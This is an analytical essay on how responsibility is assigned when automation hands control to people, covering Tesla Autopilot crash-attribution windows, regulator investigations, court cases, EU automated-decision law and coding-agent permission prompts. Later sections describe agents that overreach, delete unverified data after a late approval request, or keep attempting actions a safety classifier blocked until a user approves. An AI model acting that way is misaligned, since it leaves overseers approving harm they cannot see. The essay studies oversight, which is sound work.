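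In an August 2022 letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2022) tried to get the data that would separate these explanations. It asked for the timing of the collision warnings and emergency braking in each crash, and for everything the driver did with the steering, accelerator and brake. If the brake pedal moved first and Autopilot ended a tenth of a second later, the driver ended it. If Autopilot ended with no driver input, no emergency braking and no sensor fault, Tesla would need to explain why. Proving intent would still require more evidence, such as code with no safety purpose that ended Autopilot whenever a crash was imminent, or messages between engineers about why they wrote it.

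NHTSA has not published such a sequence for the sixteen crashes. In its closing documents, it criticises Tesla severely but doesn't accuse the company of switching Autopilot off to avoid blame. The agency may have looked and found nothing, or its case about inattentive drivers may have been strong enough without pursuing the question. The data give some support to both emergency braking and late driver input. The only evidence for deliberate avoidance is the timing, which we would expect under the other explanations too. That explanation seems the least likely, but nobody has ruled it out.

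For most purposes, it shouldn't matter whether somebody planned for Autopilot to switch off just before a crash. Saying that Autopilot was off at impact is equally misleading either way. A regulator doesn't need to prove intent if it decides in advance how recently automation must have been on before a crash to count as involved.

### How far back to look

The length of this attribution window can completely change a safety record. In ten hypothetical crashes, for example, the automation disengaged 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 2, 4, 6, 9, 15, 25 and 40 seconds before impact.

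| Attribution window | Crashes that count as involving automation |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds (on at impact) | 0 |
| 1 second | 3 |
| 5 seconds | 5 |
| 10 seconds | 7 |
| 30 seconds | 9 |

If the cars had driven ten million miles with the automation on, their maker could report no crashes under the shortest window. For the same cars, roads and drivers, it would have to report one crash for every 1.1 million miles under the longest window.

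A long window can also count crashes that the automation did not cause. A driver might take over properly before leaving the motorway, drive normally for 20 seconds, then glance at her phone and run into the car in front. A 30-second window would count that crash against the automation. A short window can exclude her crash, but it can also exclude one where the driver gets control back in the middle of a skid and tries for twelve seconds to recover before crashing.

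Somebody with enough data could estimate how many crashes a long window includes by coincidence. If drivers switch off a feature a million times and drive by hand for 30 seconds at 30 mph each time, they cover 250,000 miles within the window. At an ordinary rate of, say, one crash per million miles, about one crash would fall in the window by chance for every four million disengagements. If the actual number were ten times as high, the automation would probably have had something to do with most of those crashes. The comparison is imperfect because drivers tend to take over where driving is difficult, and crashes are more common there whoever is driving.

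A regulator looking for defects can tolerate many coincidental crashes, since investigators will throw them out later, as NHTSA did with about half of its 956. Unreported crashes are a bigger problem. A court deciding whether one driver was negligent can't rely on errors averaging out, so it has to look at what happened in that crash.

### Five seconds, ten seconds and thirty

Under the method Tesla published in November 2025, a crash counts in the FSD figures if the feature was active at any time in the five seconds before it. Tesla explained that this includes cases in which the driver takes over and those in which "the system aborts on its own shortly before impact", according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. So the simplest version of the accusation, that a crash disappears from the record when the feature switches off in the last second,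 doesn't apply to Tesla's published figures. Tesla doesn't appear to have changed the five-second window since. The car site zecar reports that Tesla drew its 2026 figures for Europe from what it calls its Vehicle Safety Report methodology, and mentions no new window.

Critics think five seconds is too short. One is Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving cars for more than 25 years. In *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), he points out that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, and that NHTSA's window for crash reports is 30 seconds. He calls the five-second window an intentional choice that removes some crashes and so makes FSD look safer.

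He is right about the direction of the error, but its size is unknown because Tesla doesn't publish the number of crashes that happen between five and 30 seconds after the system switches off. Evidence from Autopilot suggests the size varies with the kind of crash. At least 13 of the 16 emergency-scene crashes would count under Tesla's rule. Of 55 crashes in which drivers seem to have switched off Autosteer by accident, 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off, so the rule could miss up to 12.

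A ten-second figure also comes up in this debate, often in connection with Koopman and the law professor William Widen, but it has a different purpose. Their *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (2023) proposes that, for part of the time a car is handing over control, the law should not allow anyone to find the human driver contributorily negligent, that is, partly to blame for the harm. Their JURIST commentary, *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), discusses how long such a period might be. It mentions the ten seconds allowed by the European standard for automated lane keeping as an example, not as their own figure.

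This kind of grace period starts when the car asks the driver to take over, whereas an attribution window is counted back from the crash. If the car asks the driver to take over and hits something eight seconds later, both rules attribute the crash to the automation. If the car never asks, the ten seconds never start, and the grace period might not protect the driver who most needs it. This was the situation in many of the Autopilot crashes, because a driver-assistance feature can stop without asking the driver to take over. To cover such cases, a law would have to start the grace period when the system actually stopped controlling the car.

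Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, try to deal with this by sorting driving into four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and writing rules for when responsibility passes from machine to human. Koopman has also supported the longer period for collecting data. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (Koopman, 2023), he told Congress that companies should have to collect data on crashes and other events if the computer had been driving within the last 30 seconds. Supporting that period for data collection is consistent with wanting a shorter one for protecting drivers.

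### How long drivers need

All of these numbers depend on an assumption about how quickly a person can take over, and Tesla's own documents differ on this. *Article 39*, Tesla's submission in support of European approval for FSD, sets out the duties a Level 2 driver has agreed to, including that the driver "immediately performs the entire" driving task whenever required. But Tesla justifies the five-second window in its statistics by the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control, which is closer to what people can do.

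Experiments suggest that the time drivers need to take back control varies widely. Popular Science's *People are bad at taking over from autonomous cars* describes a University of Southampton study in which 26 participants drove a simulator at 70 mph and had to take over when nothing dangerous was happening. They needed from about 2 seconds to about 26. A 30-second window would cover even the slowest of them, but a five-second window would leave many of them out.

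The longest times probably overstate what people need in an emergency, because these drivers had no reason to hurry. But a fast response can still be a poor one. In an experiment reported by Insurance Journal (2016), researchers hid the road from drivers behind simulated fog, sometimes while giving them a quiz, and then cleared the screen to reveal a hazard. Drivers who had been more distracted scanned the scene for slightly longer, but this difference disappeared within two seconds and had no effect on who crashed. Drivers who kept a steady gaze on the hazard crashed less often than those whose eyes moved erratically. A driver can therefore have his eyes on the road and his hands on the wheel, and be recorded in any log as back in control, while still working out what is going on.

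Supervising a machine for a long time makes this worse. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman estimates that people who have mentally tuned out can take tens of seconds to regain a sense of their surroundings, while a drive can go from fine to fatal in five or ten seconds. He gives the example of a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, after which nobody will be ready to brake at the thousandth. Research on pilots and industrial plant operators similarly suggests that more automation tends to improve routine work but make people worse at recovering when something fails.

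If drivers take longer to regain control as automation improves, better automation requires a longer attribution window. A driver who has to correct the car every few minutes stays alert and might take over in two seconds. If she only has to correct it once a month, she may need 20 seconds. A fixed five-second window would then miss more of the crashes that began under automation, and the feature's safety would seem to have improved more than it had.

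Carmakers could also avoid some of these abrupt handovers. Tesla reports that FSD now responds to prolonged inattention with an urgent warning to take over and, if the driver does nothing, slows the car to a stop. This is much better than switching off at full speed. But it works only if the system detects the inattention, so it wouldn't help when a driver who seems attentive misses a fire engine that the software also fails to detect.

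### Agents that ask at the last moment

A software agent can also return control late. For example, an engineer might ask a coding agent to move customer records to a new database and leave it to work in auto mode. Over 40 minutes, the agent copies the records but misses a tenth of them because of a formatting error. It switches the company's website to the new database, writes a script to delete the old one, and then asks for permission to run it. The engineer approves, and the script deletes the only copy of the records the agent missed.

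According to the log, a person authorised the only step that destroyed anything. The agent's unapproved work had been harmless until then, because anyone could have compared the two databases and copied the missing records. A report that a human approved the deletion would be accurate in the same way as a report that Autopilot was off.

The engineer had much more time than a driver who gets the car back with 0.8 seconds to go. She could have spent an hour checking the copy before answering the prompt, but she had no reason to, because she couldn't tell from the request that the agent had never verified its own work.

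Not every late request is an attempt to pass on the blame, either. People want agents to ask before they delete a database, and if this agent had asked 40 minutes earlier, before writing the script, it would have had less to show the engineer. Whether a request gives someone real control depends mostly on what it tells them and what happens if they refuse. Here the engineer could have refused safely, because the old database would have stayed where it was. If the agent had already taken the website offline and could bring it back only by finishing the job, she would have had to choose between two kinds of damage, both created by the agent.

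An agent can also end up in a stricter mode just before a risky step. In Claude Code, auto mode switches to prompting the user if the agent, as Anthropic put it at the launch, "insists" on actions that the classifier keeps blocking. Involving a person at that point is sensible, but an automatic check has already rejected the requests that reach the user this way, so they are probably riskier than usual, and users approve most prompts anyway. If a user approves a blocked deletion out of habit, the record will show a human decision made after auto mode had stopped, even though the agent chose the deletion and kept attempting it.

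It isn't clear whether an agent has ever caused serious harm in this way. The Kiro interruption would be an example only if an engineer approved the deletion, and the press account suggests that none did. Cases would also be hard to recognise. If an incident report attributes the harm to a user approving a bad command, it looks the same whether the user ignored a clear warning or the agent had spent an hour preparing a step that looked routine. An agent could follow this pattern without timing its requests to avoid blame, because if it asks only before irreversible actions, its last request will always be about the action that does the damage.

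### Seconds, actions or reversible steps

A time window measured in seconds works poorly for agents. If the engineer in the database example left the request overnight and approved it the next morning, a window long enough to include the agent's last independent action could also include thousands of unrelated actions if the agent was busy.

Counting actions instead of seconds would solve the problem of the overnight wait. A rule might treat an agent as involved if it had taken any of the last ten actions without approval. But an action has no fixed size. A script with 50 commands can run as one action, while opening 20 files to check something counts as 20. If the agent had read ten files between the faulty copy and the request, the copy would not have been among the last ten actions. A developer could improve its safety record by changing how its agent divides the work, without making the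 agent safer.

The third possibility is to count back to the last point at which somebody could still have undone everything. In the example, this is just before the engineer approved the deletion. Applied mechanically, the rule would blame the engineer, which seems right if the request mentioned the missing records and unfair if it didn't. A better version would also include any earlier work by the agent that the irreversible step relied on. The deletion made sense only if the copy was complete, so the copying counts, no matter how long ago it happened or how many files the agent read afterwards.

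This would be harder to apply than a number, because an investigator would have to establish which actions depended on which others and what the engineer could have learned from the request. A more practical rule for routine reporting would require companies to report any serious loss that involved files or commands an agent had produced, whoever approved the last step, and leave the question of reversibility to the investigation. Like NHTSA's 30-second rule, it would include some cases in which the agent did nothing wrong.

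Reversibility is arguably what matters for cars too. In the emergency-scene crashes, the last chance to stop came about three and a half seconds before impact at motorway speed, and Autopilot was usually still driving. The woman who took over properly and looked at her phone 20 seconds later had plenty of chances to stop while she was driving. Counting seconds works tolerably well on the road because a car's speed ties time to distance, so a few seconds always mean roughly the same loss of options. An agent's work has no such link between time and lost options. A file it wrote last month may be as easy to correct today as it was then, provided nobody has run it.

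## When a person and a machine are both in control

Applying an attribution window requires knowing when the automation ended. In some crashes, only the automated steering had ended, so software still held the car's speed while a person was responsible for the steering. A report that allows only "on" or "off" can't describe this split accurately.

### Half of Autopilot

NHTSA found a class of these crashes during its Autopilot investigation and called them inadvertent overrides. Typically, the driver had Autosteer and cruise control on and moved the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, apparently without intending to or without noticing. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed as it drifted out of its lane. In other cases, a series of smaller wheel movements changed the car's direction, and it generally ran off the road without involving another vehicle.

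NHTSA counted 111 of these crashes in all, including 55 in its detailed analysis, which ran to August 2022. None was fatal. In 43 of the 55, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. The agency blamed the combination of inattentive drivers and Autopilot's design.

NHTSA used "Autopilot" to mean cruise control and Autosteer working at the same time. Strictly speaking, then, Autopilot was off at impact in all 111 crashes. To see how much that answer leaves out, imagine four cars that run off the same road at the same speed:

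| What happened | Steering at impact | Speed at impact | Was Autopilot on at impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features stayed on | Software | Software | Yes |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer by accident | The driver, or nobody | Software | No |
| The driver had switched on only cruise control | The driver | Software | No |
| The driver had switched on neither | The driver | The driver | No |

The second and third cars were in the same state at impact, but the third driver knew he was steering and the second driver probably didn't. A 30-second window would change the second car's answer to "yes", making it look like the first car, whose software was still steering when it left the road. An engineer would want to tell these two crashes apart, because the first car needs software that steers better and the second needs a clearer warning when Autosteer drops out.

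When NHTSA had good logs or video, it could tell whether a car was using full Autopilot or only cruise control. It set aside 131 crashes as indeterminate. It excluded another 81, seven of them fatal, because they were unrelated to Autopilot or because Autopilot wasn't fully engaged. The published counts don't separate those two reasons, so they don't show how many of the 81 crashes involved a car with only cruise control running.

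What happens when the driver nudges the wheel also depends on the make of car. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keep helping to steer while the driver moves the car within its lane, according to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) from IIHS, a safety institute that American insurers fund. General Motors' Super Cruise stops centring the car, but can resume by itself once the driver returns to the middle of the lane and stops steering. Tesla's Autopilot stops, and the driver has to switch it back on. NHTSA's testers also noticed that Autopilot resisted their attempts to steer, which they thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

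A log with one field would be ambiguous for the GM car. If a driver steers around ten potholes, the log could show that autonomy ended ten times or not at all, depending on whether the manufacturer counts a suspended feature as off.

Owners don't seem to know whether their car's system stays on when they steer. IIHS surveyed 1,260 people who regularly used one of the four systems and showed them a video of a driver gently moving a car across its lane. They tended to say that their own system would stay on and keep steering, even when it wouldn't. A Tesla owner who believes this could easily cancel Autosteer by steering and still expect the car to keep itself in its lane.

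The design may also affect how willing people are to step in. When IIHS showed owners a pickup weaving in the next lane, those with Fords and Nissans chose to stay hands-free 48% less often than those with Teslas and GM vehicles. The owners were only imagining that they were driving, and people who buy Fords may differ from people who buy Teslas. Whether a system allowed hands-free driving doesn't explain the gap, since each pair of makes included one system that did and one that didn't.

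### The crash in Spring, Texas

Many people were confused about the difference between Autosteer and cruise control after a crash in Spring, Texas, on 17 April 2021. A Tesla Model S left its owner's house in the evening, travelled about 550 feet, ran off the road at a bend and hit a tree. The car caught fire, and both men in it died. Police said nobody had been in the driver's seat, so many people assumed that Autopilot had been driving.

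Two days later, Musk wrote that the logs recovered so far showed Autopilot "was not enabled". A week after that, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told investors that Autosteer "did not and could not engage" on that road. Fox Business' *Tesla claims deadly Texas car crash may have had passenger* also quotes him as saying that the car's adaptive cruise control "only engaged" when the driver was buckled in and the car was going faster than 5 mph, and that "it only accelerated to 30 miles per hour" before the crash.

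Moravy could have been describing the crash or a test of what the car could do on that street. CBS News' *At Least One Tesla Autopilot Feature Was Active During Texas Crash* took him to mean the crash and treated the remark as a possible contradiction of Musk. Teslarati, a site that covers Tesla, took him to mean what the car could do, and criticised a congressman who had announced that Autopilot "WAS engaged".

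Musk's statement could have been true even if cruise control had been on. Tesla's manuals listed cruise control as an Autopilot feature, but Musk may have been using "Autopilot" to mean the whole set of features, as CBS News pointed out. Bryan Reimer, who studies driver assistance at MIT, told the broadcaster that people think of Autopilot as one feature when it is "two things bolted together". He thought the driver might have switched on cruise control and believed that Autosteer had come on with it. The driver would then have made the same mistake as in an inadvertent override, but at the start of the trip.

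The fire had destroyed the car's main data storage, so NTSB investigators tested a similar car on the street. In May, the NTSB (2021) reported that they could turn on cruise control but not Autosteer. In an October update, the NTSB (2021) said it had established from the damaged steering wheel and the crash recorder that people had occupied both front seats.

In its final report, nearly two years after the crash, the NTSB also concluded that cruise control was off. Electrek's *Tesla is cleared in highly publicized fatal crash* quotes the reasoning. Autosteer could not have engaged because the road had no lane markings. Cruise control could have engaged, but in the tests it took the car to only about 30 mph, and it accelerated more gently than the crashed car's recorder showed. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* page gives the probable cause as the driver's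 excessive speed and failure to control the car, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines.

Musk was therefore right, and the widespread story that nobody was at the wheel was wrong. But the investigators had to infer whether cruise control was on from how fast the car sped up. If the driver had pulled away gently and crashed at 28 mph, the data would have been consistent with either him or the software controlling the speed, and the dispute might never have been resolved.

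### What a 93% approval rate can mean

With software agents, people usually share control by approving what the agent has chosen. Users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That figure covers only one product, and Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts it counted or when. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the rate at 97%.

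Both rates exclude actions that users had already told the program not to ask about. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks.

Anthropic thinks that many people are approving prompts without reading them. It also accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, in which case we should expect a high approval rate. Someone whose agent asks 30 times a day to run the same tests ought to approve all 30. As evidence that people aren't reading, Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back when they are paying attention. But a plan is easier to read than a command, and many of the users who rejected plans may only have wanted changes.

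An experiment with a different kind of user shows why the approval rate can't settle this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, which the study counted as overreach. One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. They allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreach.

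The combined approval rate is about 73%. Real agents presumably overreach much less often than seven times in 18. If only one request in 50 had been an overreach, the same people, approving each kind of request at the same rate, would have approved 93% overall. Anthropic's figure is therefore compatible with users who stop three out of five overreaching requests, and also with users who stop one in seven but refuse slightly more of the harmless ones.

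Anthropic tried to measure how often people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

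This is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands, but the exact figure may differ in ordinary work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result while making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to want the human reviewers to look bad. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation for the misses, because about five in six testers let the command through even early in a session.

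Yan's participants did far better, perhaps because they answered only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language. They may also have welcomed some of the actions they allowed. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would appreciate. Only seven let it post publicly that they were away. The record looks the same whether a person approved an overreach carelessly or because they thought it was a good idea.

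Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. This comparison is less reliable because Yan assigned some of the group's members separately to fill it. People in all the groups reported feeling highly in control, including those who had allowed the most overreach.

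Careful reviewers can also miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained silent defects, errors that produce no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected outputs, which a log would record as active supervision, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied widely.

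Sometimes an approval prompt leaves out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 cases, some of which are also among the 80, the user approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

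The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) approved requests out of habit or fatigue, or because they needed to keep moving, so repeated approval doesn't necessarily mean that trust is growing. One had refused several requests, saw the agent continue another way, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. People also supervise agents in ways other than answering requests. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for Dhanorkar and Passi's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. A developer who approves every request and then reads every changed line may have more control than one who hesitates over each request.

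Both explanations for the 93% approval rate are probably right. Most requests are harmless, so people learn to approve them without reading them. The rate is therefore weak evidence about any particular approval, and an investigator shouldn't treat a click as proof that a person made the decision.

An automated reviewer can also misjudge what a user has agreed to. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases of an agent going too far, it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the local copies.

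### The SCHUFA ruling

European data protection law has dealt for years with decisions that humans make in name only. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to contest it and get a human to intervene.

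Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a company can't avoid it, at least on paper, by paying somebody to press a button. Under the 2018 EU guidelines, quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), a company cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". An employee who routinely applies automated profiles without actually influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement.

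The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the credit-scoring company SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

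The CJEU rejected that division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The referring German court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The judges reasoned that a score that largely determines the outcome already affects the applicant significantly, so producing it is itself an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how the score works.

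Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" at a prompt is in much the same position as the bank, because she makes the final choice but the information that matters is held elsewhere. Article 22 wouldn't normally cover the deletion of her files, because that isn't a decision about a person. It could cover an agent that rejects job applicants while a recruiter clicks "approve".

The ruling also has a weakness. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the outcome rests on a factual finding about how strongly banks rely on the scores. But agreement in almost all cases can be read in the same two ways as a 93% approval rate. The banks may have been deferring to SCHUFA, or their staff may have looked at each file and independently reached the same view. The CJEU accepted the German court's description, so it didn't have to determine which was true, but somebody would have to in a case about a different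 score or a more sceptical bank.

Later decisions and guidance have focused on what the human must contribute and what the company must explain. In a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's judges confirmed that a customer refused a phone contract after an automated credit check had a right to meaningful information about the check, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a non-binding report on making human oversight effective, which Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) summarises. The rules may change, since governments agreed on their position for amending EU data protection law only in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

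In Britain, draft guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) updated in March 2026 treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*. The ICO also spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. If employers can make this mistake in good faith, asking them whether a human was involved won't produce reliable answers.

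### Three alternatives to a switch

If "on" and "off" don't fit shared control, investigators could grade autonomy by degree, ask who could have prevented the harm, or record each function separately. Two cases can test these approaches. In the first, a driver using Autosteer and cruise control reaches for her sunglasses and tugs the wheel. Autosteer cancels, cruise control holds 65 mph, and the car leaves the road four seconds later. In the second, a coding agent writes a script called setup.py and asks permission to run it. The user approves, and the script deletes the only copy of some survey data.

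Less automation isn't always safer, especially when the driver doesn't know that some of it has switched off. Control comes in degrees, so grading it seems natural. On SAE's scale, Autosteer and cruise control together are Level 2, and cruise control alone is Level 1. When a tug on the steering wheel turns off Autosteer but leaves cruise control on, the car drops a level just as it becomes more dangerous.

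Higher levels of automation can fail in the same way as lower ones. In comments on a proposed rule for automated trucks, the NTSB compared a fatal crash of an automated test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, with four crashes of Level 2 cars. In all five crashes, the person who was supposed to be supervising wasn't doing so.

For the agent, a grade might be the share of actions that ran without approval. If the user had approved all 40 actions in the session, the agent would score zero for autonomy, even though nobody had looked at the deletion. A more refined scale could weight each approval by how often reviewers catch a dangerous command, using figures like Anthropic's 5% for late in a session. But such a figure is an average over many people and can't show whether this user read this prompt. Grades are more useful before a session, for choosing how tightly to restrict an agent or for comparing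 two products.

The question of who could have prevented the harm is closer to what people want to know. It distinguishes between two crashes that might look the same in a record of which mode was on. In Tempe, the operator was looking at a phone. In a Las Vegas crash that the NTSB also discusses, the attendant on an automated shuttle was paying attention, but he lacked an adequate way to take over because the shuttle had no ordinary controls.

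In the sunglasses case, however, the question has at least two good answers. The driver could have steered back if she had noticed in time, and Tesla could have designed Autosteer to resume automatically after a small movement, as GM did with its system. Similarly, in the setup.py case, the user could have opened the script, the agent could have checked the folder before deleting it, and the developer could have made the prompt list the files at risk. A court can divide responsibility among several parties, as the jury in the Benavides case did over a driver's pedal press. But the answers depend on what we can reasonably expect of each party, so the question is a poor one for an incident form, especially if an interested party fills it in.

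Recording each function separately works better. For the car, the record would show that a force on the wheel cancelled Autosteer four seconds before impact and that cruise control stayed on. An investigator could recognise an inadvertent override from those entries. The record shouldn't automatically list "driver" under steering once Autosteer is off, because perhaps nobody was steering for those four seconds. It should also include safety features. In its investigation of two fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB noted that drivers can turn off automatic emergency braking and still use hands-free driving, so "BlueCruise on" doesn't establish whether the car would have braked for an obstacle by itself.

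Somebody must decide what an agent's functions are, because it has no steering wheel or pedals. A workable list might be who proposed the action, who wrote the code, who approved the action and what the approver could see. In the second case, the agent proposed the action and wrote all the code, and the user approved one line of text that didn't mention a deletion. This list is much more informative than "human approved", though it doesn't show whether the user read the line.

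Keeping a separate record for each function also leaves the other two options open. Someone with these records can work out a grade or start asking who could have prevented the harm, but can't recover the records from a grade alone. Separate records are needed in cases like the Katy crash, where a foot was on the accelerator and the steering was in doubt. But no federal rule requires carmakers to keep them, and the NTSB's BlueCruise report (2026) lists that gap among the safety problems with partial automation.

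## Who holds the records and who can check them

Even if a carmaker records every function separately, a dispute may remain unsettled, because someone also has to receive the record, find it years later and show it to people outside the company. Tesla does most of this work for its own cars, and it has a stake in what the records contain.

### Crashes that Tesla never hears about

Tesla's cars can send data to the company almost immediately after a crash, but only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives the impact. Tesla also receives data mostly for crashes that set off one of the car's explosive safety devices, which inflate the airbags, tighten the seat belts or raise the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. During its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of in this way.

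In NHTSA's national data for 2021, airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that police reported. The crashes Tesla misses are probably mostly minor, so their absence should distort a count of deaths less than a count of collisions. But a car can kill a pedestrian without its airbags deploying, and a crash violent enough to break the antenna is more likely than most to have hurt somebody.

The gap also affects crash rates, because Tesla collects mileage over the same connection. A car that has lost its signal can presumably send its mileage later, but a car whose antenna broke in a crash may never report that crash. Crash rates based on these data would then be too low, whether or not Autopilot was on. A comparison of the two rates would be less distorted if cars lose crash data equally often with Autopilot on and off.

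Tesla still knows far more about its crashes than most of its rivals do about theirs. Most of the other companies NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to file a claim after a crash, so their totals can look lower than Tesla's because they hear about fewer crashes. Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026), published by Electrek, reports that Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of all Level 2 crash reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes. The difference in how companies learn of crashes helps explain that share.

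Lambert believes that Teslas also drive more miles on driver assistance than any other make, which would raise Tesla's count of reported crashes even if every company had equally good data. But NHTSA concluded that better data didn't fully account for the difference between Tesla's crash reports and other companies'. It based its case against Autopilot partly on details of the crashes, such as how long a hazard had been visible, rather than on a simple comparison of totals.

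### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

The connection worked after the crash that led to Benavides v. Tesla, and the record still went missing for years.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured. In a later court filing, Tesla (2025) stressed that McGee had been speeding and had kept his foot on the accelerator. This overrode the cruise control, but Autosteer was still working.

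Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla, arguing that it should not have let McGee use Autopilot on that road and that the car had failed to keep him attentive or warn him. To support this, they wanted to know what the car had detected. After a crash, a Tesla saves the relevant data in a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make an "augmented video", which shows what the car's systems were detecting and commanding before the impact.

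The plaintiffs began asking for these data in May 2023. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it normally lists an incoming snapshot in an index under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer, then unpacks it and stores the files under a second ID for the trip. Its staff couldn't find either ID and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

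But the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Both sides inspected them that October. Tesla retrieved some more log data, but the plaintiffs' experts recovered the entire snapshot from the Autopilot computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then accepted that it had had the data all along.

The copy in the car could easily have been lost too. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that after Tesla's system confirmed it had received the snapshot, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as was routine. About two months later, a police investigator took the computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot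 computer. Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

Switching on the computer was risky because it could start a software update and endanger the snapshot. When Tesla proposed switching it on again in 2024, a hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found the key data within minutes.

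The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the snapshot. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against the company, or at least to accept as established that Autopilot was defective. Tesla replied that it had searched diligently and that its mistake was reasonable or, at worst, negligent.

In April 2025 Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had wilfully withheld or tried to destroy anything. She attributed the delay to Tesla's "negligent failure" to locate and produce evidence it had held since the litigation began. She ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent obtaining and analysing the snapshot, but refused the harsher penalties, partly because the plaintiffs had received everything about three months before the trial.

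According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database, but Bloom's order describes the snapshot as being on Tesla's servers all along. These accounts are still hard to reconcile. Both could be true if somebody deleted the index entry and left the files behind, but neither confirms this.

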